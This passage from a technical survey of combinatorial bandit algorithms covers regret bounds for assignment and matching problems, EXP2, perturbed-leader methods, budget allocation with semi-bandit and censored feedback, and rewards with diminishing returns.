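The table leaves out constants and, in the last row, a possible factor of √(log(d/m)). The upper bounds hold for any feasible sets of size m. The lower bounds hold for the worst collection of sets, so matchings need a separate lower-bound proof. Under full information, an adversary can give each agent K/M resources of its own and assign a loss of 1 to every other agent-resource pair. The agents then face separate problems with a total regret of order M√(T ln(K/M)), which matches the upper bound's order if K is at least M².

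The full-bandit rate took longest to settle. Audibert and colleagues proved a lower bound of order m√(dT) and conjectured that it was the true rate, although the best known upper bound was of order m^(3/2)√(dT log(d/m)). *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) disproved the conjecture by raising the lower bound to m^(3/2)√(dT), up to a factor of √(log T). It also proved the same lower bound directly for matchings, provided there are at least twice as many resources as agents.

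The adversary picks a secret best matching and gives its pairs slightly lower losses than the rest. In each round it then adds the same random number to the loss of every pair. As on routes whose links share one random reward, the variance of a matching's total then grows like M² instead of M, and the extra noise raises the regret by a factor of √M. This instance would be easy with semi-bandit feedback, because the planner could remove the shared noise completely by subtracting one pair's loss from another's in the same round, which it can't do when it sees only totals.

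*Improved Regret Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Ito, Hatano and colleagues, 2019) removed the factor √(log T) from the lower bound by using strongly correlated losses that are always 0 or 1. The result also covers ranking, a matching problem. The paper also proved that regret of order m√(dT) is achievable, up to logarithmic factors, if the losses of different base arms are independent. The conjectured rate is therefore correct for independent losses, and the extra regret in the lower bound comes from correlation.

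For assignment, seeing each agent's result instead of only the total reduces worst-case regret by a factor of M, the number of agents. A planner who sees only totals needs about M² times as many rounds to reach the same average regret per round, or 100 times as many with ten agents. Seeing the whole table, including the rewards that unused agent-resource pairs would have given, would reduce worst-case regret by a further factor of √(K/ln K), where K is the number of resources. This factor is only about 2 with ten resources.

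### Exponential weights over whole matchings

A more direct approach, which Audibert and colleagues call EXP2, gives every matching the weight exp(−η × its estimated total loss so far) and draws matchings in proportion to their weights. For assignment, its best known bounds are of order M^(3/2)√(T ln K) with full information and M^(3/2)√(KT ln K) with semi-bandit feedback. Both are larger than the bounds for the entropy version of mirror descent by a factor of √M. EXP2 can also be hard to run, because the sum of all the weights is the permanent of a table of pair weights, and there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for computing permanents exactly.

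Audibert and colleagues proved that no learning rate can rescue EXP2 in general. In their example there are d base arms in two halves. The learner must choose any d/4 arms from one half, and one of the two fixed blocks of d/4 arms that make up the other. All losses are visible. They consider two adversaries:

- The adversary makes the two blocks costly in alternate rounds. After one block has been costly, EXP2 shifts towards the other just before that one becomes costly. The regret is (dT/16) · tanh(ηd/8), which is small only if η is small.
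- The adversary makes d/4 of the arms in the free half slightly cheaper than the others, in every round. A learner with a small η takes a long time to find them, and the regret is at least d ln 2/(12η), or dT/12 if that is smaller.

Even with the best compromise, EXP2 has regret of at least 0.01d^(3/2)√T, whereas mirror descent achieves order d√T. The difference comes from how much each method lowers the odds of a block with high losses. If every arm in a block has a loss of 1, EXP2 multiplies the odds of that block by exp(−ηd/4). Mirror descent with relative entropy multiplies them by only exp(−η), because it updates each arm separately and the projection does not compound the changes. It can therefore use a learning rate large enough for the free half without changing the blocks' odds too much.

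The proof covers only this collection of sets under full information, so it does not rule out a better bound for EXP2 on matchings. The scale of the losses also matters. *Minimax Policies for Combinatorial Prediction Games* (Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2011) shows that EXP2 is optimal under full information if the total loss of any feasible set is at most 1.

### Adding noise and running the Hungarian algorithm

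Mirror descent needs a projection and a split in every round. Neu and Bartók (2013) proposed a method that takes less computation, based on "follow the perturbed leader", which dates back to Hannan (1957). The planner subtracts random noise from each pair's scaled estimated total loss, then runs the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching with the lowest sum. The noise already makes the choice of matching random, so the planner doesn't need a lottery.

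Importance weighting divides a pair's loss by the probability of using that pair, but this method never computes that probability. Neu and Bartók estimate its inverse by simulation. After using a matching, the planner redraws the noise and reruns the Hungarian algorithm until the pair appears again. If the pair has probability x, this takes 1/x reruns on average, so multiplying the loss by the number of reruns gives an unbiased estimate.

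Chen and Honda (2025), in *Note on Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader in Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problems*, give a short proof that the expected number of reruns per round is at most d, the number of agent-task pairs. If the planner uses a pair with probability x, it then needs 1/x reruns on average. Rare pairs therefore require more reruns but are used less often, and each pair contributes x · 1/x = 1 to the expected number. The same reruns can serve several pairs, so the total is at most d. With ten agents and ten tasks, that is at most 100 runs of the Hungarian algorithm per round on average.

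The regret bound of Neu and Bartók is of order m√(dT log d), or M^(3/2)√(KT ln(MK)) for assignment. This is worse than the minimax rate, M√(KT), by a factor of √M and a logarithmic factor. Neu improved the method for cases where some matching works well throughout. His bound is of order M^(3/2)√(K · min(L*, T) · ln K), where L* is the total loss of the best matching. Apart from constants, this is smaller than the minimax rate when L* is below T/(M ln K). For ten agents and ten tasks, the best matching's loss, summed over all agents, would have to average less than about 0.04 per round.

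Neu's algorithm limits the size of the noise so that the algorithm never uses a pair whose estimated loss is much higher than that of the alternatives. The estimated losses of bad pairs then stop growing, so the regret bound can depend on the best matching's loss instead of on T.

Other kinds of noise remove the factor of √m, at least for the channel problem, where every set of m base arms is feasible. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Further Efficient Algorithm with Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees*, proved a bound of order √(mdT) for noise from Fréchet and Pareto distributions, which produce very large values more often than the exponential noise in Neu's algorithm. They also shortened the resampling. For an arm outside the current top m, they draw only noise that meets a condition necessary for the arm's selection, then correct for the probability of that condition. This reduces the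 expected computation per round from order d² to order md(log(d/m) + 1). Their proof relies on ranking individual base arms, so it doesn't extend directly to matchings.

### One algorithm for fixed and changing rewards

A planner rarely knows whether the means are fixed. CombUCB1 has logarithmic regret if they are but can fail completely against an adversary, and the standard OSMD bound grows like √T in both cases. Zimmert, Luo and Wei (2019), in *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously*, gave the first algorithm with both guarantees for any collection of feasible sets, including matchings. For assignment its regret is of order

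M²K ln T / Δ + M²/Δ if the means are fixed, and M√(KT) in every case.

The algorithm doesn't need to know T, Δ or which case applies. Its minimax bound also lacks CombUCB1's factor of √(ln T). Its logarithmic bound holds even if the mean losses drift, as long as the same matching is better in expectation than each of the others by at least some constant in every round.

Like OSMD, the algorithm keeps a fractional table. In round t it chooses the table x that minimizes the estimated total loss plus √t times

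Σ [−√x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where the sum is over all pairs. The two terms matter at opposite ends of the range. When x is near 0, the planner seldom sees the pair, as in an ordinary bandit problem, and the square root keeps it exploring at the right rate. When x is near 1, the planner sees the pair in almost every round, as under full information, and the logarithmic term is the appropriate one. Pairs in the best matching therefore get different treatment from the others, although the algorithm doesn't know which they are.

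With fixed means, the logarithm comes from combining an upper and a lower bound on the regret. Apart from constants, the analysis bounds the regret in round t by the sum of √(x/t) over the pairs outside the best matching, where x is the probability of using the pair. Suppose each use of such a pair adds at least δ to the regret, so the regret is at least the sum of δx over the same pairs. Twice the upper bound minus the lower bound is still an upper bound, so it is enough to control expressions like √(x/t) − δx. Each is at most 1/(4δt), and summing over T rounds gives about ln T/(4δ) per pair. The adversarial worst case requires x to stay large, but with fixed means a large x would produce more regret than the upper bound allows.

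A planner may already have an acceptable policy and want to improve on it without doing much worse while learning. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents DUET, which mixes a learner with such a baseline. Its expected regret relative to the baseline is of order ln T. Its regret relative to any fixed matching is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against an adversary, and grows as a power of ln T when losses follow a fixed distribution and one matching is best.

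DUET estimates all losses by importance weighting and runs two tests. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds a budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with more weight on the baseline. If instead the baseline has done much worse than the best matching, DUET doubles the weight on the learner. Estimated gains from earlier phases then offset most of the possible loss from a failed phase.

The baseline must use every pair with positive probability, since otherwise it provides no information about some of them. Hu and colleagues prove that without this condition, logarithmic regret to the baseline can force regret of order T/ln T to the best action. For assignment, a baseline can easily meet the condition by picking one of the K rotations at random, which uses every pair with probability 1/K even though it leaves out almost all matchings. Some loss in the √T bound is unavoidable, because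 Even-Dar and others (2008) showed that an algorithm with regret of order √T to the better of two options must, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T to their average.

### When one pair reveals another

Feedback can also lie between semi-bandit and full information. In some ad auctions, for example, the exchange announces the winning bid, so a bidder can work out what any higher bid would have earned. *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback* (Wen, 2025) represents such feedback as a graph on the base arms, where an arrow from a to b means choosing a also reveals b's reward. The key quantity is the independence number α, the size of the largest group of base arms in which none reveals another. It is 1 under full information and d under semi-bandit feedback.

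If every set of m base arms is feasible, the minimax regret is of order

m√T + √(αmT),

up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that T is large enough and that each base arm either reveals itself or is revealed by all the others. Wen achieves this rate with a form of OSMD, but the choice of lottery now matters. Many lotteries give the same probability to each base arm, and under semi-bandit feedback the standard OSMD bound is the same for all of them. With a graph, a lottery that tends to choose similar arms together wastes observations, because those arms reveal the same things. Wen proves that OSMD with a badly chosen lottery can have regret of order m√(αT). His algorithm avoids this with negatively correlated sampling, in which choosing one base arm never makes another more likely.

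Such a lottery exists when the only constraint is a budget of m base arms. It also exists when each agent picks one resource and any number of agents can share it, since the agents can then draw independently. It is no longer guaranteed to exist when each resource is limited to one agent. With two agents and two tasks, A1 and B2 always occur together, so they are positively correlated whenever the planner randomizes. In the three-agent table above, A2 has probability 0.5 and B1 has probability 0.6, so negative correlation would require them to occur together at most 30% of the time, but every lottery for that table uses both at least 40% of the time.

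For feasible sets without such a lottery, Wen proves an upper bound of order m√(αT), up to logarithmic factors, and shows that this rate is unavoidable for some collections of sets. For matchings the bound is M√(αT), which improves on the semi-bandit rate of M√(KT) only if α is below K. The bound can also be much larger than the achievable regret. Suppose that M = K and one agent's use of a resource reveals its loss for every agent. Then α = K, and the bound is no better than the semi-bandit rate. But every matching uses all the resources, so the planner sees the whole table of losses in every round and can achieve M√(T ln K).

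## Dividing a limited budget among tasks of unknown difficulty

In the assignment problems so far, an agent either gets a resource or does not. Memory, bandwidth and working time can be split, so the planner must decide how much to give each task. *Optimal Resource Allocation with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Lattimore, Crammer and Szepesvári, 2014) introduced a simple model of this problem. Its motivating example was a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. A program succeeds in a round if everything it needs is in the cache.

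There are K tasks and a budget of 1, which the planner gets afresh in every round. A task that receives a share x succeeds with probability

min(1, x/ν),

where ν is the task's difficulty, the share at which success becomes certain. The planner doesn't know the difficulties but sees separately whether each task succeeded.

If the planner knew the difficulties, it should fully supply the easiest task, then the next easiest, and so on, and give whatever is left to the first task it cannot fully supply. This division is best because each unit of budget adds 1/ν expected successes to a task until the task is fully supplied, and nothing after that. Moving budget from a harder task to an easier one that still lacks some therefore always raises the expected number of successes.

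Suppose the first of two tasks has difficulty 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the budget is just enough for both.

| Share of task 1 | Share of task 2 | Expected successes | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.83 = 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.875 + 0.83 = 1.71 | 0.29 |

If the second task had difficulty 0.8, the best division would still be 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 1.75 expected successes. Fully supplying the harder task first would leave 0.2 for the easier one and give 1.5.

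### Why a generous share teaches little

If the first task needs a share of 0.4 and the planner gives it 0.7, the task succeeds every time. It would also succeed at any other difficulty up to 0.7, so the planner can't learn that 0.4 would have been enough by repeating the same allocation.

When a task's share x is below ν, its success rate is x/ν, so dividing each result (1 or 0) by x gives an unbiased estimate of 1/ν. The variance of this estimate is (1/ν)(1/x − 1/ν). For the first task, this is 18.75 at a share of 0.1, 6.25 at 0.2 and 0.16 at 0.39. The most informative shares are therefore just below the threshold, and these are also nearly the best shares to use.

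### Starting from optimistic difficulties

The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues keeps a lower confidence bound on each task's difficulty, which amounts to assuming that every task is as easy as the data allow. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the tasks from the lowest bound to the highest.
2. Give each task in turn a share equal to its bound, until the budget runs out.
3. Observe the results and update the bounds.

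With bounds of 0.35 and 0.5, the planner uses the division in the last row of the table and leaves 0.15 of the budget unspent. This reduces the reward somewhat, but it keeps both shares in the range where the results are informative.

The planner estimates 1/ν, the reciprocal of a task's difficulty, by dividing a weighted count of successes by the sum of the task's shares, weighted the same way. A round in which the task received share x has weight 1/(1 − x/u), where u is the current upper bound on the difficulty, so rounds with shares close to u count most. After n rounds in which a task received a share equal to the lower bound on its difficulty, the uncertainty about 1/ν is of order (ln T)/n. For smaller shares, it falls only like 1/√n, as in an ordinary bandit problem. In simulations with difficulties 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted estimate led to much lower regret than an unweighted one.

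The planner also needs an initial positive lower bound on each task's difficulty. To find one, it gives a new task 1/2 of the budget, then 1/4, and so on, until the task fails. The failure proves that the difficulty is above the last share.

The regret depends on ℓ, the number of tasks the budget can fully supply. The gap Δ between two tasks is the difference between their values of 1/ν.

| Tasks the budget covers | Growth of the regret bound |
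|---|---|
| None | Σ ln T / Δ, as in an ordinary bandit |
| All | K(ln T)², with no gaps |
| All but one | K(ln T)², plus terms that depend only on the logarithms of the gaps |
| Some other number | ℓ(ln T)², plus Σ ln T / Δ for choosing which task gets the remainder |

The squared logarithm comes from adding up the shortfalls over all rounds. Each fully supplied task is short by about (ln T)/t in round t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so each such task's total shortfall is about (ln T)².

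Lattimore and colleagues also proved a minimax lower bound of √(KT)/(16√2). Their proof uses tasks of difficulty 2, one of them slightly easier, so a task given the whole budget succeeds only about half the time. The best plan is then to spend it all on one task. The bound therefore shows that the problem is as hard as an ordinary bandit when the budget is scarce, but it doesn't apply when the budget covers some of the tasks.

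### Using failures as proof

*A Better Resource Allocation Algorithm with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Dagan and Crammer, 2018) reduces the squared logarithm in the regret bound to a single logarithm. The earlier confidence bounds had to hold in all T rounds at once, which required a margin of order ln T/t. But a failure at share x proves that ν is above x, so a bound based on failures needs no margin.

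Dagan and Crammer start with a single task and a planner who pays for each unit of budget. The best share is then ν if ν is at most 1. In round t, the planner gives the task its current lower bound plus 2/t. If the task fails, that share becomes the new bound. The bound never exceeds ν, so the planner wastes at most 2/t on over-supply in round t, and at most 2(ln T + 1) over T rounds.

Under-supply is self-correcting because each failure raises the bound by 2/t. If the bound is too low by ε, the task fails with probability at least ε − 2/t. The expected shortfall after t rounds is therefore at most 4/(t + 1), so the expected number of failures is at most 2(ln T + 1). The total regret is at most 4(ln T + 1).

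With several tasks, the remaining budget may be too small to give a task more than its failure-based lower bound, and a failure then cannot raise that bound. The planner therefore keeps a second lower bound, based on success rates, and ranks the tasks by the larger of the two. If the remaining budget is above a task's failure-based bound but below the share the rule would assign, the planner tosses a coin. The task gets either the whole remainder, which can raise the failure-based bound, or an amount equal to that bound, which improves the estimate from success rates.

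With the tasks numbered from easiest to hardest, the regret is of order

ln T · [ℓ + ν_{ℓ+1}/(ν_{ℓ+1} − ν_ℓ) + Σ_{k>ℓ+1} νₖ/(νₖ − ν_{ℓ+1})],

plus a constant, and the planner doesn't need to know T. If the budget covers every task, only the first term remains.

For the lower bound, Dagan and Crammer draw the difficulties of r easy tasks at random between 1/(2r) and 1/r, and add r harder tasks of difficulty 2/r. The budget always covers the easy tasks, but every algorithm's regret, averaged over the random difficulties, is at least about (r/32) ln T, because after t rounds it can estimate each difficulty only to within about 1/(rt). Because the bound is an average, it doesn't give a rate for any particular set of tasks.

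Their simulations compared the two algorithms:

| Tasks | Covered by the budget | Rounds | Regret, 2014 algorithm | Regret, 2018 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.4 and 0.6) | 2 | 262,144 | 7,053 | 43 |
| 100 | 99 | 262,144 | 352,173 | 1,167 |
| 50 | 24 | 16,384 | 27,681 | 721 |
| 50 | 9 | 262,144 | 21,665 | 1,544 |

The improvement is smallest in the last row, where the budget covers few tasks. Much of the problem there is choosing which task gets the remainder, and both algorithms have a similar bound for that part. *Linear Multi-Resource Allocation with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Lattimore, Crammer and Szepesvari, 2015) extends the model to several types of resource and obtains nearly optimal regret.

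### Tasks that need their full share

*Censored Semi-Bandits* (Verma, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks where a share slightly below the threshold can lose the whole reward, rather than a small part of it as in the linear model. In its example, a police force divides Q units of patrol time among K places. In each round, someone plans a crime at place i with probability μᵢ, but goes ahead only if the place's share is below a threshold θᵢ. The police don't see the crimes they prevent, so they can't estimate μᵢ while place i is protected.

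If all places have the same threshold θ, the budget protects c = min(⌊Q/θ⌋, K) of them. The planner needs to know θ only precisely enough to determine c. With four places and Q = 1, for example, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 both allow two protected places, so the planner can use binary search over just the values 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. A crime at a place that received the trial share proves that the share is too low, and a long enough run without one suggests that it is sufficient.

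The planner then protects c places and observes the other K − c, aiming to leave the places with the lowest crime rates unprotected. This is the problem of choosing several channels at once, with losses in place of rewards and the unprotected places as the chosen arms. Verma and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same regret once the threshold is known, so the multiple-plays lower bound also applies here. They use MP-TS for this stage.

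They call the combined algorithm asymptotically optimal, but their theorem shows only that its regret has the right order. The search also takes a number of rounds proportional to ln T, which adds to the leading constant.

When thresholds differ between places, choosing which places to protect is a knapsack problem, in which the planner maximizes the total crime rate of the protected places while keeping their total threshold within Q. If the best plan leaves r units unused and the planner overestimates each threshold by at most r/K, the best plan still fits the budget, and every plan that exceeded the budget still exceeds it. Binary search reaches this precision in about log₂(1 + K/r) steps per place. After the search, the problem is a combinatorial semi-bandit with a knapsack oracle. The regret is of order mK ln T/Δ, where m is the largest number of unprotected places.

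If r = 0, the planner would need to know the thresholds exactly, and Verma and colleagues call such instances "hopeless". Their own test with different thresholds appears to be one. It has a budget of 2 and five places:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rate | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| Threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The best plan protects places 1, 2 and 4, which uses the whole budget. If the planner overestimates any of those three thresholds even slightly, the plan appears to exceed the budget. Protecting places 1, 2 and 5 instead adds 0.28 to the regret in every round. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this test.

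Bachoc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Budget Allocation with Censored Semi-Bandit Feedback*, prove that regret in such cases can be as large as possible. They consider two tasks with thresholds b and 1 − b, each of which succeeds if and only if its share of the budget meets its threshold. The planner knows that the thresholds sum to 1 but doesn't know b. Every division except the exact one completes a single task and reveals only whether b is higher or lower than the first task's share. Binary search gets closer to b, but in any given round it hits b exactly for only finitely many values of b. The worst-case regret over T rounds is therefore T.

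If two tasks have thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, dividing the budget into 0.39 and 0.61 loses one success per round because the first task falls short of its threshold. In the linear model, the same error loses 0.025 expected successes per round.

### Known success curves, unknown values

Censoring can also work the other way. *Censored Semi-Bandits for Resource Allocation* (Verma, 2021) gives the example of an auction, where a bidder learns an item's value only by winning it. Bachoc and colleagues analyze this kind of feedback for a planner who knows how each task's chance of success depends on its share of the budget but doesn't know what a success is worth.

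For arbitrary increasing success curves, a UCB rule has regret of order K√T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on K√T in the worst case, even with access to the value of every task in every round.

Diminishing returns make the problem much easier. Suppose two tasks each succeed with probability √x when given a share x of the budget, and their successes are worth 0.8 and 0.6 on average. The best division is 0.64 and 0.36, which earns 1.0 per round on average. A planner who believes the first value is 0.7 divides the budget 0.58 to 0.42 and loses only 0.002 per round. If the planner believes it is 0.6, the error doubles and the loss rises to 0.010.

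The reward is flat near the best division, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Every task keeps a substantial share of the budget, so the squared error falls like ln T/t and the total regret is of order (ln T)². Bachoc and colleagues deliberately left the constant loose, at about 10²³ for this example, so only the growth rate is informative. They also show that a planner who sees only the total reward can have regret of at least √T/140 with the same two curves.

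In *Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback*, Montanari, Fiegel and colleagues (2026) study a problem in which the planner can't tell why a task failed. In a timed quiz, for example, a student may fail a question because they had too little time or because they would never have solved it. The planner doesn't know the probability that the student can solve the question or the distribution of the time needed, and sees the time taken only when the answer is correct.

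The RA-UCB algorithm first estimates the distribution of answer times from answers that arrived within a fixed cut-off time. The average of these times doesn't depend on how much longer the planner would have waited, so it identifies the distribution. The algorithm then uses the overall success rate to estimate the chance that the student can solve the question. The regret is of order K^(3/2)√T up to logarithmic factors, or (K ln T)² when diminishing returns are strong enough.

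Both bounds require the best division to give every task at least the cut-off time. Montanari and colleagues also prove a lower bound of √(KT)/32, but on instances where the best division puts the whole budget on one task, so this bound doesn't show that √T is necessary under the upper bound's assumptions.

### Taking the same item several times

*Multi-Play Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problem* (Nakamura, Kuroki and Chen, 2025) covers resources that come in whole units, such as trucks. The learner can take base arm i up to nᵢ times in one round and observes a separate loss each time. An action is a list of whole numbers, one per base arm, instead of a set of arms. In the paper's main example, suppliers send trucks to customers, and each number is the count of trucks on one route. The trucks leaving each supplier must add up to its fleet, and those reaching each customer must add up to its demand.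 If every fleet and every demand is 1, the plans are matchings.

A learner could reduce this to an ordinary semi-bandit by making a separate copy of a route for each truck. But the algorithm would then keep separate statistics for copies with the same mean, and large fleets would require very many copies.

Their first algorithm, GenCTS, is Thompson sampling without copies: every truck's result updates a single distribution for its route. For losses that add up, the regret is of order

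n² log m · ln T · Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ,

where n is the largest nᵢ, m is the largest number of different routes in a plan, and Δᵢ is the smallest gap of any suboptimal plan that uses route i.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that GenCTS improves on Thompson sampling with copies, but they include the factor n² in both bounds. With copies, the learner uses each arm at most once, so the factor is 1. Their experiment has six routes, n = 5 and 20 copies. Ignoring logarithms and differences in gaps, the bounds scale as 6 × 25 = 150 for GenCTS and 20 for the version with copies. GenCTS therefore has the worse proven bound, although its measured regret was lower.

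They also compare GenCTS with a lower bound of order N ln T/Δ times the number of copies, where N is the largest number of trucks in a plan. This bound is for disjoint routes whose links share one random reward, so it does not apply to independent losses. They leave open the question of a lower bound for algorithms without copies.

The second algorithm, GenLBINFV, draws each plan from a fractional one, as OSMD does. With fixed means, its regret is of order

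ln T · Σᵢ λσᵢ²/Δᵢ,

summed over the routes outside the best plan. Here σᵢ² is the variance of one truck's loss and λ is at most N. Routes with predictable costs therefore add little. The algorithm also has a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when losses change arbitrarily.

The experiment had three suppliers with 1, 4 and 5 trucks and two customers who needed 4 and 6. Each new algorithm had lower average regret than its counterpart with copies over 30 runs of 10,000 rounds. In a second test, the mean cost of each route changed from c to 1 − c after 2,000 rounds, which reversed the ranking of the routes. Both Thompson sampling methods then had linear regret, while GenLBINFV adapted. These fleets allow only nine plans, so the tests show the benefit of pooling observations but not how the algorithms perform on large transport problems.

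## Allocating bundles whose values do not add up

Suppose a planner sends backup generators to hospitals before each storm, and a hospital keeps its power if at least one of its generators starts. If each generator starts half the time, independently of the others, the first gives a hospital a 50% chance of power and the second raises that to only 75%. The average number of hospitals with power is 0.75 if two generators go to one hospital, and 1 if they go to different hospitals. A planner who adds up the values of the generator-hospital pairs would rate these two plans equally.

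### Rewards that are monotone and smooth

Chen, Wang and Yuan (2013), in *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended the UCB approach to rewards of this kind. The planner still sees the result of every chosen base arm, here whether each generator started. The expected reward of a feasible set can be any function of the base arms' means that meets two conditions:

- Monotonicity: raising a mean never lowers the expected reward.
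- Bounded smoothness: if no mean in the set changes by more than x, the expected reward changes by at most f(x), where f is an increasing function.

If the chances of m generators each rise by x, the average number of hospitals that stay powered rises by at most mx, so f(x) = mx in the example.

The CUCB algorithm uses the same margins as CombUCB1 and caps each index at 1. It then passes the indices to an oracle, which chooses a set using the known relation between the means and the reward. With probability at least β, the oracle must return a set worth at least a fraction α of the best one.

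Optimism still works with such an oracle. Suppose every index is at least the true mean and the oracle succeeds. The chosen set's value under the indices is then at least α times the highest value of any set under the indices. By monotonicity, that highest value is at least the true optimum, so the chosen set's value under the indices is at least α times the true optimum. By smoothness, its true value is at most f(2x) below its value under the indices, where x is the largest margin in the set. CUCB therefore stops choosing a set once f(2x) is less than the set's shortfall from α times the true optimum.

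If f(x) = Bx, the regret against the fraction αβ of the optimum is at most

Σᵢ (12B²/Δᵢ) ln T + a constant,

where Δᵢ is the smallest shortfall below α times the optimum among the bad sets that contain base arm i. There is also a minimax bound of 2B√(6dT ln T) plus a constant.

The framework requires a bundle's expected reward to depend only on the means of its items. This fails when a bundle is worth as much as its best item. An item always worth 0.5 has the same mean as one worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, but two items of the first kind are worth 0.5 together, while two independent items of the second kind are worth 0.75 on average. *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit with General Reward Functions* (2016) covers such cases with an oracle that takes whole distributions as input. Kim and colleagues extend their method, which rarely calls the oracle, to general rewards. Its regret is of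 order L√(mdT) up to logarithmic factors, where L is the largest possible reward.

Chen, Wang and Yuan also applied their theorem to viral marketing, where a message spreads from the chosen people to others. The learner sees the results of some links it didn't choose, but only if the message happens to reach them. In *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2014) withdrew the claim that the theorem applied to this case and extended the model to cover it. If some link has only a probability p of being reached, the leading term of the new bound can grow by a factor of order 1/p.

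### Regret against a fraction of the optimum

The benchmark is weaker for computational reasons. *Combinatorial Allocation Bandits with Nonlinear Arm Utility* (2026), which studies a planner who sees each user's response but not the resulting utility, cites a limit for dividing items with diminishing returns. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best total value, even if it can look up the value of any bundle.

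This limit also applies to a fast learner. Given a problem with known values, anyone could simulate the rewards, run the learner and keep the best division it tried. If the learner's regret against a fraction above the limit grew like a polynomial in the problem's size times T raised to a power below 1, this procedure would exceed the limit.

A planner can have low regret against 63% of the optimum and still lose a lot compared with the optimum itself. Suppose the best division keeps two hospitals powered on average, so the benchmark is about 1.26. A planner who always uses a division worth 1.3 has a regret of about −360 after 10,000 rounds, but loses 7,000 compared with the best division. The gap-dependent bound doesn't include this loss either, because every set above the benchmark counts as good. The benchmark is also the same for an oracle that barely meets its guarantee and one that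 usually finds the optimum.

The factor β, the probability that the oracle succeeds, is easier to improve. If the oracle succeeds half the time, the benchmark falls to about 32% of the optimum. But a planner who can compute the expected reward of any set from given means can run the oracle ten times per round and keep the best set, which raises β to 0.999.

### Weighting slopes by noise

For a single hospital with m generators, CUCB's bound with B = m is too pessimistic. The chance of power is most sensitive to the generators' success rates when those rates are all close to zero. But a generator that almost never starts gives nearly the same result every time, so a few trials are enough to estimate its rate accurately.

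Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Batch-Size Independent Regret Bounds for the Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, combine sensitivity and noise in one measure, called Gini-weighted smoothness. Let r be the expected reward of a set. The measure γ is an upper limit, over all feasible sets and all possible means, on

√(Σᵢ μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) · (∂r/∂μᵢ)²).

The factor μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) is the variance of a result that equals 1 with probability μᵢ and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the rate at which the reward changes with the mean μᵢ. The expression therefore approximates the standard deviation of a reward estimate based on one independent observation of each base arm.

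The table gives its value for ten generators with the same success rate. The last column gives the value it would have if the reward were the number of generators that started.

| Success rate | Slope of the chance of power | Expression for the chance of power | Expression for the number started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1.58 |

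The largest value for a plain sum is √m/2, which grows with the number of generators, while the largest value for the chance of power is at most 1/√e, or about 0.61, for any number of generators. Merlis and Mannor's algorithm benefits from this because its margins shrink when a base arm's results vary little.

Merlis and Mannor proved in 2020 that the same measure sets the lower bounds. Under mild assumptions, every monotone smooth reward function has instances with regret of at least order

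γ²d ln T/Δ, and γ√(dT) in the minimax case.

Known upper bounds match these lower bounds apart from logarithmic factors. For a sum, γ² is m/4, so the formulas give the usual rates md ln T/Δ and √(mdT). For the chance of power, the factor m disappears. The planner cannot avoid regret of order d ln T/Δ in that case, because every feasible set might contain the same m − 1 generators that never start and one other, which leaves an ordinary bandit with d − m + 1 arms.

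These bounds, like the lower bound from disjoint paths, hold for the worst collection of feasible sets, so the rate for a particular constraint, such as dividing items among agents, needs its own proof.

### Dividing items when only the total is visible

An agent's values are submodular, or have diminishing returns, if an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. The submodular welfare problem is to divide items among such agents to maximize their total value. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem* (Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal, 2026) studies a planner who divides K items among M agents in each round, giving each item to at most one agent. The planner doesn't know the agents' values and sees only a noisy total between 0 and 1 after each round.

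The paper describes the agents as non-communicating, but a single learner chooses every division, so this differs from the problem in which users choose without a coordinator. The pseudocode also records each agent's value separately, although in the model the learner observes only the total. The learner could still find one agent's value for a bundle by giving that agent the bundle and the others nothing, since the total is then that agent's value.

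The method builds on an offline algorithm called continuous greedy:

1. Start with a table of fractions, one for each agent-item pair, all equal to zero.
2. Draw random bundles according to the current fractions and estimate how much each item would add, on average, to each agent's bundle.
3. For each item, find the agent to whom it would add most and raise that agent's fraction by a small step λ.
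4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fractions for each item sum to 1, then round the table to a division of whole items.

The fraction 1 − 1/e comes from diminishing returns. At any point, giving each agent its bundle from the best division, on top of what it already has, would raise the total value by at least the current shortfall from the optimum. A step of size λ therefore removes a fraction of about λ of the shortfall. After 1/λ steps, the remaining shortfall is about (1 − λ)^(1/λ) of the optimum, which is close to 1/e when λ is small.

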